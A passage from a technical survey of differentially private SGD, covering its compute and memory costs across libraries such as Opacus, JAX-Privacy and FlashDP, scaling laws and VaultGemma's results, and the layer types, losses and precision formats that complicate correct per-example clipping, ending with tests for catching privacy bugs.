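DP-SGD takes more computing time than ordinary training because each example takes longer to process and the added noise means each update needs far more examples. Better software has removed much of the slowdown per example. When a model is trained from scratch, the larger batches add much more computing time than that slowdown does, and even enormous batches have not closed the accuracy gap with non-private training.

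### How much slower Opacus is

*Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues, 2024) compared the speed of ordinary PyTorch training with that of the standard version of Opacus, which builds every per-example gradient. The comparison covered full fine-tuning of several image networks on CIFAR-100, using one A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory. Opacus was 2.6 times slower on the smallest Vision Transformer (5.7 million parameters), 3.2 times slower on the largest (631 million), and 4 to 8 times slower on ResNets, which are convolutional networks. Making a ResNet's layers wider slowed private training much more than adding layers did.

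They also timed each part of the training loop, with the same physical batch size for both methods:

| Part of the loop | Ordinary training | Opacus |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 81 ms | 102 ms |
| Backward pass | 164 ms | 681 ms |
| Clipping and adding up | 0 ms | 27 ms |
| Parameter update | 38 ms | 100 ms |
| Total | 283 ms | 909 ms |

The backward pass accounts for 83% of the extra time. Clipping itself takes little time, and almost all of the delay comes from computing the separate gradients that clipping requires.

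Private training increases memory use more than training time. For ViT-Base, a Vision Transformer with 87 million parameters, the largest physical batch that fits on the A100 falls from 268 examples to 35, because the standard method stores a gradient for each example and 35 of them take up 12 GB. Ghost clipping finds the gradient norms without building these gradients, which raises the limit to 257. Book-keeping was slightly faster than ghost clipping, but its limit is 209 because it stores the output gradients to avoid a second backward pass. According to Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues, efficient clipping methods roughly halve the slowdown from private training. A trainer doesn't need the largest physical batch that fits, because speed stops improving noticeably well below that size.

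The slowdown also shrinks when many GPUs share the work, because private training spends longer computing between exchanges of gradients and so waits for the network less often. On 80 V100 GPUs, Opacus ran at 69% of the speed that perfect scaling would give, compared with 53% for ordinary training, which offsets about a quarter of the slowdown.

### Faster software

*JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google library that computes per-example gradients for a small group of examples at a time, clips them and adds them to a running total, instead of using ghost clipping. The user chooses the group size, so memory use can range from that needed for one example to that needed for a full physical batch.

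The paper's speed tests cover three kinds of network at about 1, 10 and 100 million parameters. It reports every speed relative to ordinary training in JAX. This makes Opacus, a PyTorch library, look worse on transformers than it is, because ordinary PyTorch training was also slower than JAX on them. The table below instead compares each library with ordinary training in its own framework.

| Network | Parameters | JAX-Privacy | Opacus |
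|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 1 million | 2.0 times slower | 6.6 times slower |
| Convolutional | 10 million | 2.1 | 10.5 |
| Convolutional | 100 million | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| State-space | 1 million | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| State-space | 10 million | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| State-space | 100 million | 1.2 | no result |
| Transformer | 1 million | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Transformer | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Transformer | 100 million | 1.6 | no result |

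(State-space models process sequences by updating a running summary.) The two libraries slow training by similar amounts on transformers, but differ widely on the other two kinds of network. The library's own developers ran these tests with synthetic data on a small GPU, an RTX 3060 with 12 GB of memory. They ran Opacus with its default settings, which don't include ghost clipping.

*FlashDP*, the per-layer method mentioned earlier, saves time by moving less data. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip itself. Standard implementations write per-example gradients to the main memory, read them back to find the norms, and read them again to clip them. FlashDP works through each layer in blocks that fit in the fast memory, where it computes, measures and clips the gradients. When *FlashDP* compared several methods on the medium-sized GPT-2, with four texts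 of 1,024 tokens at a time on an 80 GB A100, the results relative to ordinary training were:

| Method | Memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Opacus | 119% | 63% |
| Ghost clipping | 93% | 57% |
| Book-keeping | 112% | 67% |
| FlashDP | 100% | 80% |

On Llama-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, FlashDP reached 90% of the speed of non-private training across four A100 GPUs. The test measured speed and did not produce a finished private model. All the methods compared clipped each layer separately with a fixed limit. He and colleagues found that such limits reduce accuracy, so part of FlashDP's speed may come from a choice that makes the model worse.

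### The cost of varying batch sizes

The standard privacy calculation assumes Poisson sampling, which makes batch size vary from step to step. JAX compiles a program for arrays of a particular size and must recompile it when that size changes. In Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues' tests, repeated compilation cancelled out much of JAX's speed advantage.

They solve this by processing only full physical batches and giving any surplus examples a weight of zero. With an expected batch of 25,000 and physical batches of 250, this wastes at most 1% of the work. Their JAX version was only about 1.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch training, although some of that result is due to the difference between JAX and PyTorch.

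Padding takes up a smaller share of the batch as batches grow. When the sampling rate is low, the standard deviation of the batch size is about the square root of the average batch size. That is 64 examples (1.6%) for an average of 4,096, and 720 examples (0.14%) for an average of 518,000.

### Why the noise calls for large batches

The noise added to a model with a billion parameters is very long compared with the gradient. Let C = 1 and σ = 0.614, the value Google used for VaultGemma. Each coordinate of the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.614, and the whole vector has a length of about

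σ·√d = 0.614 × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 19,400.

Dividing the noise added to the summed gradients by the batch size gives the noise on the mean gradient. Its length is about 38 with a batch of 512 and 0.04 with a batch of 518,000. The mean of the clipped gradients can't be longer than 1, and is usually much shorter because the gradients of different examples partly cancel.

Training can still make progress when the ratio of noise to gradient is 38 to 1. The noise points in a random direction in a billion-dimensional space, so its component along the true gradient is only about 0.614/512 = 0.0012. Each step still moves the model the right distance downhill, but it also moves the model 38 times as far in directions unrelated to the data. Over many steps, the useful movements add up while the random ones partly cancel. If the gradient had length 1 and never changed, the total useful movement would equal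 the total random movement after about 1,440 steps. With the larger batch, it would exceed the random movement after a single step.

More steps or larger batches also require a higher σ for the same ε. With the dataset and number of steps fixed, σ rises only slightly with batch size while σ is below about 1, so a larger batch still reduces the noise in the average gradient. Well above 1, σ rises about as fast as the batch size, so a larger batch no longer reduces that noise. VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 is a little below this turning point.

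With a fixed number of passes over the data, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* found that the noise level alone is then a poor guide to the best batch size, because the model also needs enough steps to learn. In its fine-tuning experiments, the best batch size was smaller when privacy was stronger. The case for very large batches is therefore strongest when the trainer has the compute to process more examples in total.

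### What the scaling laws recommend

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the resources used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out such laws for DP-SGD with the Adam optimiser. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters.

McKenna and colleagues used batches of 1,024 throughout and varied the noise-batch ratio, σ/B, because testing every combination of model size, batch size, privacy level and dataset size would have taken far too much compute. This ratio is the standard deviation of the noise on the mean gradient when C = 1. A privacy accountant can calculate it for any batch size, ε, dataset size and number of steps, so the measured losses can be used to predict the results of runs that nobody has carried out. They assume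 that a larger batch helps mainly by reducing the privacy noise, and ignore the benefit of a more accurate estimate of the true gradient. They note that their method may therefore underestimate the value of large batches.

The main advice for private training is to use a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual. With 10²² arithmetic operations and data from 100 million people, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for the best non-private model. A common rule for non-private training is 20 tokens of text per parameter. For private training with ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter.

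To see how much this matters, they compared three ways to spend 10¹⁹ operations on data from 10 million people:

| Model | Parameters | Steps | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertLarge | 335 million | 7,500 | 1,295 |
| BertMedium | 41 million | 5,000 | 15,879 |
| BertTiny | 4.5 million | 2,500 | 283,061 |

The first of the three configurations is close to what the non-private rule gives, and it performed very badly at most privacy levels. The last is what an expert who cares only about large batches might choose. At reasonable values of ε, a run with the recommended settings matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computation. Many combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps came within 1% of the lowest loss, so the exact settings matter less than the general direction. As ε rises, the best choice shifts slightly towards larger models, smaller batches and more steps.

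With a fixed amount of data and a fixed privacy level, more computing power eventually stops reducing the loss. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, this happens at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Lowering the loss further requires more data or weaker privacy. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take data from a billion people, ε of about 10, and 10²³ operations.

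### VaultGemma

Google used an updated version of these laws to plan VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2 27B, a much larger non-private model. The team shortened each training sequence to 1,024 tokens so that it could use larger batches.

Training ran on 2,048 of Google's TPU v6e chips, each with its own copy of the model. Each chip processed four examples at a time and did this 64 times before each update, so a batch could hold up to 524,288 examples. The expected batch size was 517,989, so about 1.2% of the slots usually held padding. This margin is almost nine standard deviations of the batch size, so the software would practically never have had to drop examples.

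VaultGemma processed about 52 billion sequences, or 53 trillion tokens, over 100,000 updates. That is roughly four passes over the data and 53,000 tokens per parameter. Non-private models also often exceed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, but Gemma 2 27B, which trained on 13 trillion tokens, used only about 480 per parameter. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee for each sequence is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its final loss was within 1% of the scaling laws' prediction.

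Settings from small experiments may still be hard to carry over to this scale. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) derives rules for adjusting settings as models get wider, but these rules assume that noise dominates the gradient. At the large batch sizes used in private pretraining, the noise becomes small and different rules apply. The paper leaves the range between these two cases, and the effect of adding layers, to future work.

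The *VaultGemma* technical report compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a newer non-private model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (likely endings) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
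| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-C (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. VaultGemma beats GPT-2 on three of the six tests they share and loses on the other three. On ARC-C, a multiple-choice test that usually offers four answers, it does little better than guessing. Gemma 3 was trained without privacy but also with a different recipe, so DP-SGD doesn't account for all of the gap between it and VaultGemma.

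Google tested for memorisation and found none in VaultGemma, but some in every Gemma model trained without DP-SGD. Diwan and colleagues chose passages that are frequently repeated. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of these word for word, and 9.8% when allowed five attempts at each. Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9%, and 13.6% with five attempts.

VaultGemma was the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy when it was released in September 2025, according to Sinha and McKenna. Researchers were still using it as their example of private pretraining a year later. People have privately fine-tuned larger models, as He and colleagues did with GPT-3, but those models were first pretrained without differential privacy.

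### Accuracy on facts

VaultGemma's largest loss in the table is on general knowledge. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, looked more closely at this weakness. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and asked it to write the article. A second language model split the result into single claims and checked each one against the real article. The percentages of correct claims were:

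| Articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, mostly products since 2020 | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science, created since 2020 | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B had the same mixture of training data as VaultGemma, but it has about twice as many parameters. The science articles are the most worrying case, because VaultGemma and GPT-2 did about equally well on them, even though the articles were probably in VaultGemma's training data and did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-2.

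Ramesh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, to find out how often a fact has to occur before a private model learns it. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it saw 900 times in total.

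Differential privacy doesn't require a model to lose this much. If a fact occurs in 60 examples, ε = 13 for each example becomes ε = 780 for the group, which puts practically no limit on what the model may learn from them. The loss occurred because the noise was too strong for this training run. The experiment shows that DP-SGD can block common knowledge as well as private details, but it had only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds probably won't hold for other models and datasets.

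The private models' output was no more cautious about facts they had not learned. Ramesh and colleagues found that DP-SGD spreads the probability of the next token over more candidates, which makes wrong answers more likely. A trainer can miss this problem by checking only perplexity, the usual measure of quality, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In the study's fine-tuning tests, the private model often had better perplexity than the non-private one but still generated more false claims.

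### Why fine-tuning costs less

Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on public data without noise. The model only has to learn a task or a style from the private data, which takes far fewer steps, and the trainer can keep most of the parameters fixed. Fixed parameters need no gradients and no noise. If only 10 million out of a billion parameters change, the noise vector is a tenth as long. With σ = 0.614 and a batch of 512, the length of the noise added to the mean gradient falls from 38 to 3.8.

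Training fewer parameters also reduces the extra time and memory. In PyTorch's tests, developers fine-tuned the last layers of BERT, about 7.6 million of its more than 100 million parameters, on a GPU with 16 GB. With 1,024 examples at a time, an update took 4.2 seconds without privacy and 5 seconds with ghost clipping, and both used 12.7 GB. Standard Opacus ran out of memory at 512 examples. The forward pass, which DP-SGD doesn't change, took most of the time. For an internal Meta model with about 100 billion parameters, 40 million of them trainable, ghost clipping used 95% less memory than standard DP-SGD and about as much as ordinary training.

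In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mellum, JetBrains' 4-billion-parameter code-completion model, on the company's own code. They trained only small LoRA modules, with batches of 512. One pass over 80,000 examples took about 156 updates, compared with 100,000 updates for VaultGemma. On three measures of completion quality, the private model achieved between 70% and 92% of the improvement that a non-private model gained from 8 million examples.

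The guarantee was weak, however. Its ε was about 30, which allows adding or removing one training example to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of roughly 10 trillion. Grigorenko and colleagues argue that the protection is better in practice, because an attack that guesses whether a piece of code was in the training data scored 0.901 against the non-private model but 0.606 against the private one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the private model also trained on a hundredth of the data, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from DP-SGD.

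Private fine-tuning is less effective when the data contain new facts. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles that were newer than its original training data. On the AI articles, the share of correct claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7% without privacy. With privacy, it rose only to 33.8% at ε = 16 and fell to 31.6% at ε = 8. Fine-tuning had little effect on what the model had learned during pretraining.

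Some kinds of fine-tuning also still take much more time and memory with DP-SGD. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) tested DP-SGD on preference training, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model which answers people prefer. For Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, DP-SGD took six times as long as ordinary training and needed more than 80 GB of memory on each GPU. Even at ε = 16, the model learned almost nothing about people's preferences, and changing the clipping norm from 0.1 to 100 didn't help. Two other models gave similar results, which suggests that the problem is not specific to Qwen. However, the paper proposes a competing method, so its authors had less reason to optimise DP-SGD.

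Private fine-tuning also protects only the fine-tuning data. If the original model memorised someone's phone number during pretraining, fine-tuning with DP-SGD doesn't remove it. Google gives this as its main reason for pretraining VaultGemma privately, even though that takes much more compute.

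## What DP-SGD needs to reach inside a model

DP-SGD needs more access to a model than ordinary training does, because it has to isolate the effect of each example. There are four requirements:

1. The software can change the weights it trains.
2. The loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a single example.
3. The software can read the activations and output gradients of every trainable layer.
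4. For each type of trainable layer, the software has a rule that turns these into a per-example gradient or its norm.

Only the fast clipping methods need the last two. A program that runs ordinary backpropagation on one example at a time doesn't, but it is usually far too slow.

### Weights the software can find and change

DP-SGD training requires access to the model's weights, not just a service that returns its outputs. Opacus also requires each trained weight to be an ordinary PyTorch parameter, because it attaches the per-example gradients to that parameter. In the PyTorch forum thread *Model contains incompatible modules*, deponce asked about an error from a model whose code had deleted one layer's weight. This probably left Opacus nowhere to attach that layer's gradients.

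Every weight that learns from the private data needs clipping and noise. Opacus lets users leave some trained weights out, but an unprotected weight can reveal an example however much noise the others get. Another forum thread, *DPOptimizer*, mentions an exception, the generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces data and a discriminator learns to tell generated data from real data. Only the discriminator sees the private examples, so if its training is private, the generator's training is post-processing. The user in the thread hoped to do the same with a different kind of model, but the reply warned that the guarantee may not hold even if no error message appears.

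### Batch normalisation

Clipping limits an example's influence only if that example affects no gradient except its own. Batch normalisation, a standard layer in image networks, violates this condition. For each feature, it subtracts the batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

Suppose three examples have activations of 1, 2 and 3. If we leave out the division for simplicity, the layer subtracts their average of 2 and outputs −1, 0 and 1. Adding a fourth example with an activation of 10 raises the average to 4, so the first three outputs become −3, −2 and −1. The third output has changed sign, so if the third example's output gradient stays the same, its gradient for the next weight changes sign too.

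Clipping doesn't prevent this. In the worst case, the new example reverses the gradients of all the others, and each reversal changes the sum by 2C. In a batch of 4,096, one example could then change the sum by 8,191C instead of C.

Batch normalisation also keeps running averages of its statistics for use after training. *On the effect of normalization layers on Differentially Private training* (2020) points out that these averages are part of the finished model, so they need noise and a share of the privacy budget. Opacus checks models before training and rejects those that use batch normalisation.

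The usual remedy is to normalise within each example. Layer normalisation does this across all the features of one example, and group normalisation across groups of an image's channels. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) confirms that both are compatible with the standard privacy analysis. De and colleagues, in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), used group normalisation with 16 groups. They stress that in residual networks, where each block computes a correction and adds it to the block's input, the normalisation has to be in the part that computes the correction.

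A model can also keep batch normalisation by using public data. The 2020 paper on normalisation layers adds a fixed set of public examples to the network's input during training and testing, and doesn't keep running averages. The usual sensitivity bound holds only if the software normalises each private example with the public examples and no other private ones.

The trainer can also normalise the data once before training, using each channel's mean and variance over the training set. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026), this tended to work better than group normalisation on CIFAR-10 and on EyePACS, a collection of eye scans. But the mean and variance depend on every private example, so the trainer has to compute them with differential privacy or take them from public data.

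### Losses that compare examples

A loss function can mix examples even if every layer keeps them apart. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. In a common version called InfoNCE, the loss for image i is

−ln(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)),

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between one copy of image i and the other copy of image j, and the sum runs over the batch. Removing one image takes a term out of every other image's denominator, which changes all of their gradients.

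*Differentially Private Variational Autoencoders with Term-wise Gradient Aggregation* (2020) examines the same problem in models that learn to compress and reconstruct data. Some of these models have an extra loss term that depends on the whole batch, so with per-example clipping, the sensitivity grows in proportion to the batch size. If the gradient of that term is instead clipped as one vector for the whole batch, one example can change the result by at most 2C, whatever the batch size. But the clipped vector's length is at most C, so increasing the batch size no longer strengthens the gradient relative to the noise.

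A compromise is to split the batch into separate groups of k examples, compare examples only within their group, and clip each group's gradient. Adding an example then changes only one clipped vector, as long as it doesn't rearrange the other groups. Like the grouped clipping in TensorFlow Privacy, this needs noise 2k times as large on the mean. *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (2026) also works with groups and reviews the alternatives. Some researchers avoid the problem by using a loss that does split by example, such as reconstructing the hidden parts of a single image. Others add noise to the table of similarities, but their privacy proof assumes a limit on each gradient's sensitivity that is hard to guarantee for a deep network. Earlier methods that kept the contrastive loss severely reduced quality.

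In principle, software could derive a limit on sensitivity from the network's formula. Ziller, Usynin and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis in differentially private machine learning using hybrid automatic differentiation*, built a system that derives an explicit formula for the gradient's length, which the trainer can use to find the maximum length if the inputs and weights are also limited. They estimated that compiling a network with 2.5 million parameters would take about 60 hours on one processor core, and that the time grows with the square of the number of parameters. At that rate, compiling a network with a billion parameters would take about 1,100 years on one core.

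### Fused operations and compiled code

Opacus's hooks can read only what enters and leaves a layer. Fast GPU code often combines several operations into a single fused kernel, which doesn't expose the values in between. PyTorch's standard LSTM, a recurrent layer, can process a whole sequence this way, so the hooks can't read the activations at each time step.

Opacus therefore supplies its own version, DPLSTM. According to the Opacus tutorial, it works like the standard layer, with some restrictions. It is also slow. Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues (2021) found in *Opacus* that the library's recurrent layers took up to 11 times as long as the standard ones, even before computing per-example gradients.

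Compilers cause a similar difficulty. When Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues tried to compile private training in PyTorch, the compiler did not recognise Opacus's hooks and left them uncompiled, so training was no faster. They estimate that a fix would take a huge amount of work, because each case needs its own kernel. FlashDP shows that fusion can work with DP-SGD when someone writes a kernel to combine them.

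JAX largely avoids the problem because vmap transforms the code before compilation, so the compiler receives the per-example calculation as ordinary code. McKenna and colleagues built JAX-Privacy's clipping from general tools like vmap, and it needs no separate rule for each layer type. They criticise ghost clipping because it has to be built into specific layers and takes considerable expertise to verify.

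### A rule for each type of layer

Convolutional layers were the first major obstacle because Abadi and colleagues had no efficient way to compute per-example gradients for them in TensorFlow in 2016. For CIFAR-10, they trained the convolutional layers on a similar image collection that they treated as public, then froze them and trained only the later layers privately. Software libraries now have rules for computing these gradients for convolutions, but may still lack them for less common layers.

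The ResNets that Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues tested use weight standardisation, which rescales a convolution's weights before applying them. PrivateVision and FastDP, the libraries they used for ghost clipping and book-keeping, did not support this layer and couldn't run the ResNets, so the comparison left out mixed ghost clipping on the kind of network it suits best. The obstacle was the software, because DP-SGD can train networks with weight standardisation, as De and colleagues did.

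Treating such a layer as an ordinary convolution would be unsafe. For example, a layer might store a weight w but multiply its input by 2w. The standard formula gives the gradient for 2w, but the gradient for w is twice as long. If the software uses the standard formula to decide how much to clip, the clipped gradient can have length 2C.

Opacus users can write and register a function that computes per-example gradients for a custom layer. For some layers without a hand-written function, Opacus can use functorch, PyTorch's counterpart to vmap. McKenna and colleagues note that Opacus offers the fast methods only for layers based on matrix multiplication.

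### Weights that a model uses twice

Many language models use one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to score possible next tokens at the output. This is called weight tying. Each use contributes to the gradient, so if the contributions are g₁ and g₂, one example's gradient for the matrix is g₁ + g₂. Its squared length is

‖g₁ + g₂‖² = ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + 2⟨g₁, g₂⟩,

where ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Software that treats the two uses as separate layers leaves out this cross-term.

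Let C = 1, and suppose g₁ and g₂ are equal, each with length 3. The true gradient has length 6, but adding the squared lengths and taking the square root gives √18, or about 4.24. The software divides the gradient by 4.24, which leaves a length of 1.41 instead of 1. In general, the clipped gradient can be as long as √2·C for a matrix that the model uses twice, and √m·C for one it uses m times.

The noise is still scaled to C, so the stated guarantee fails. In the worst case, the run is only as private as one with a noise multiplier of σ/√2. In Abadi and colleagues' main example, this would raise ε from 1.26 to about 1.8. If g₁ and g₂ point in opposite directions, the software overestimates the norm and clips too much, which harms only accuracy.

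In *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*, El Mais, Chehab and colleagues tested whether it is better to give the two uses separate matrices. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and a smaller version, DistilGPT2, to classify text. The results on SST-2 at ε = 3, averaged over five runs, were:

| Model | Matrices | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
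| DistilGPT2 | Tied | 86.77% | 80.61% |
| DistilGPT2 | Separate | 86.77% | 83.23% |
| GPT-2 | Tied | 89.09% | 78.44% |
| GPT-2 | Separate | 89.09% | 81.48% |

These private results come from ordinary clipping with the correct norm, so the missing cross-term doesn't explain the difference. Separate matrices also did better on two other tasks, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. They add about 39 million parameters but make standard ghost clipping exact, which cut memory use by about two thirds on SST-2 without changing accuracy.

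El Mais and colleagues argue that the larger model size can't explain the gain, because tied and separate matrices did equally well without privacy. But that comparison is weak evidence. The two versions should receive different updates during training, so it is surprising that their average accuracies and the reported variation between runs match to two decimal places for both models. The study also covers only two small, old models.

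They also tried ghost clipping with the cross-term included. It gave the right norms, but training DistilGPT2 took 877 minutes instead of 110. They say they know of no way to compute the cross-term without building the gradients. In fact, the method behind ghost clipping works here too. For token xₛ at position s, let eₛ be the gradient that arrives at its input vector. For position t, let hₜ be the activation that enters the output layer, and let pₜ be the gradient for the scores of all possible next tokens. Then

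⟨g₁, g₂⟩ = Σₛ Σₜ pₜ[xₛ] · (hₜ · eₛ),

where pₜ[xₛ] is the entry of pₜ for token xₛ. For texts of 128 tokens, the longest in the study, this takes two tables of 16,384 numbers per example, compared with 38.6 million numbers for the matrix's gradient. The long training time therefore probably reflects how they implemented the correction, not an unavoidable cost.

### Models split across many devices

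When a model is too large for one GPU, each GPU can store a part of every layer. In PyTorch's implementation, FSDP2, each GPU collects a layer's full weights when it needs them, then discards the parts it doesn't store. Each GPU processes its own examples from start to finish, so it can compute their gradient norms independently.

PyTorch's *Enabling Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2) in Opacus* describes how ghost clipping works when a model is split across GPUs. In the first backward pass, Opacus has to compute each layer's gradient norms before the GPU discards the weights it gathered from other GPUs. The second backward pass produces the sum of the clipped gradients and splits it among the GPUs, and each GPU adds noise to its own part. The noise has to be independent across GPUs, because if two GPUs used the same random numbers, an observer could subtract one part from the other and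 cancel the noise.

With this method, PyTorch's developers could fine-tune nearly all of Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs. When every GPU held a full copy of the model, even one example per GPU needed too much memory. The method doesn't support tied weights, so they froze the embedding layers. It also doesn't support freezing or unfreezing layers partway through training.

In *Zero Redundancy Distributed Learning with Differential Privacy*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a similar system called DP-ZeRO and ran it on models with up to 100 billion trainable parameters. At that size it was almost as fast as the non-private version, but the largest runs didn't measure the quality of a finished model. By default, DP-ZeRO clips each layer separately, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. In JAX-Privacy, users decide how to split the data and the model, and the library splits DP-SGD's extra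 values the same way.

### Lower-precision numbers

Ordinary training often uses mixed precision, with 16-bit numbers for the forward and backward passes to save time and memory, and 32-bit numbers for the weight updates. Some layers still calculate in 32 bits, so a layer's activations and output gradients can have different formats. Opacus had to add code to combine them.

One common format, fp16, rounds very small gradients to zero. To prevent this, training software often multiplies the loss by 1,000 or more before the backward pass and divides the gradient by the same number afterwards. DP-ZeRO's developers warn against doing this with DP-SGD. Clipping shortens the enlarged gradient to at most C, so the later division makes it 1,000 times too short. The enlarged values or their squares can also exceed 65,504, the largest number in fp16. For example, an output gradient of 10 becomes 10,000,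 and its square is 100 million. Another 16-bit format, bf16, covers a much wider range and usually doesn't need this scaling.

However, bf16 is less precise. PyTorch's *Introducing Mixed Precision Training in Opacus* reports that using bf16 for everything, including the weights, reduced accuracy when DP-SGD fine-tuned the last few layers of BERT. Mixed precision restored the accuracy. When DP-SGD trained LoRA's small matrices instead, bf16 did at least as well as 32-bit numbers. PyTorch's developers suspect the results differ because normalisation layers need more precision and LoRA doesn't train them.

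The privacy theory also assumes that the noise comes from a continuous normal distribution. A computer can only approximate one, and the gaps between the numbers it can represent may leak information. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues warn that lower precision may increase this risk. Noise that takes only discrete values avoids the problem in theory, but it is less convenient and may reduce accuracy.

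### Frozen layers and adapters

The trainer can often avoid these difficulties by freezing layers. A frozen layer needs no clipping, noise or per-example gradient rule. It needs usable derivatives only if there are trainable layers before it, because the backward pass then has to go through it. Even batch normalisation is safe when frozen, provided it uses fixed averages from public pretraining instead of averages from the current batch.

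For the layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, LoRA's two matrices have 82,000 parameters in total at rank 8, compared with 16.8 million in the original layer. Each matrix is a simple linear layer, so the software needs only the standard rule. Opacus's developers say in a forum post, *LoRA + DP-SGD tutorial*, that combining LoRA with DP-SGD needs no conceptual change to the privacy analysis. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* that LoRA also reduces the amount of data devices have to send in federated learning.

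The per-example gradients of LoRA's matrices are so small that building these gradients usually takes less memory than ghost clipping. For the matrix that takes the 2,048 inputs, ghost clipping saves memory only for texts shorter than about 90 tokens. LoRA still requires access to the inside of the model, because the trainer has to insert the matrices and backpropagate to them.

### Tests to run before training

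A privacy bug rarely causes a crash. McKenna and colleagues warn that it can go unnoticed because the model may train smoothly and even become more accurate. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), people have found bugs in many implementations of differential privacy, and tools that check code without running it don't work well on DP-SGD. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) lists the most common bugs as wrong sensitivities, wrong amounts of noise, faulty noise functions, and private data affecting code meant to be independent of them. A few tests on a small batch can catch many of these bugs before an expensive run.

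The most useful test compares the fast method with a simple loop, with noise and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network) turned off in both. The loop runs backpropagation on each example separately, clips each example's full gradient, and adds up the results. Yousefpour and colleagues describe this loop as slow but correct. The fast method should give the same sum, apart from small rounding errors. A larger difference can reveal a missing cross-term, a wrong layer rule or a mistake in averaging.

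*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes a published method that mistakenly divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping instead of after. With C = 1 and 100 examples, a gradient of length 50 becomes 0.5 and is not clipped. It then contributes 0.5 to the average, 50 times the 0.01 that correct clipping would allow.

One way to check that examples don't affect each other is to replace one with a very different example and recompute the gradients. The per-example gradients of the others should stay the same. The model has to be in training mode, because batch normalisation uses fixed averages in evaluation mode and would pass the test. Any dropout has to use the same random numbers both times. This test matters even if Opacus accepts the model. The reply in *DPOptimizer* calls this a weak point of the library's checks, because they may miss unusual batch handling. For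 instance, software for graph data often joins several graphs into one large graph, so each row of the input is a node instead of a whole example.

The clipping limit needs a separate test, using a batch of one example with the noise turned off and C set far below the usual gradient length. The gradient that reaches the optimiser, before division by the batch size, should have length C and never more. The test should compute this length directly from the gradient, counting tied weights once, rather than rely on the clipping code's norm. If that norm is wrong, the clipped gradient will still appear to have length C.

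An empty batch, which Poisson sampling can produce, is also worth testing. The result should be pure noise with standard deviation σC in every trainable coordinate. An example whose gradient contains an invalid number should not make the whole sum invalid, since that would reveal the example's presence. JAX-Privacy handles both cases, and its clipping function also reports its sensitivity, which helps keep the noise at the right level.

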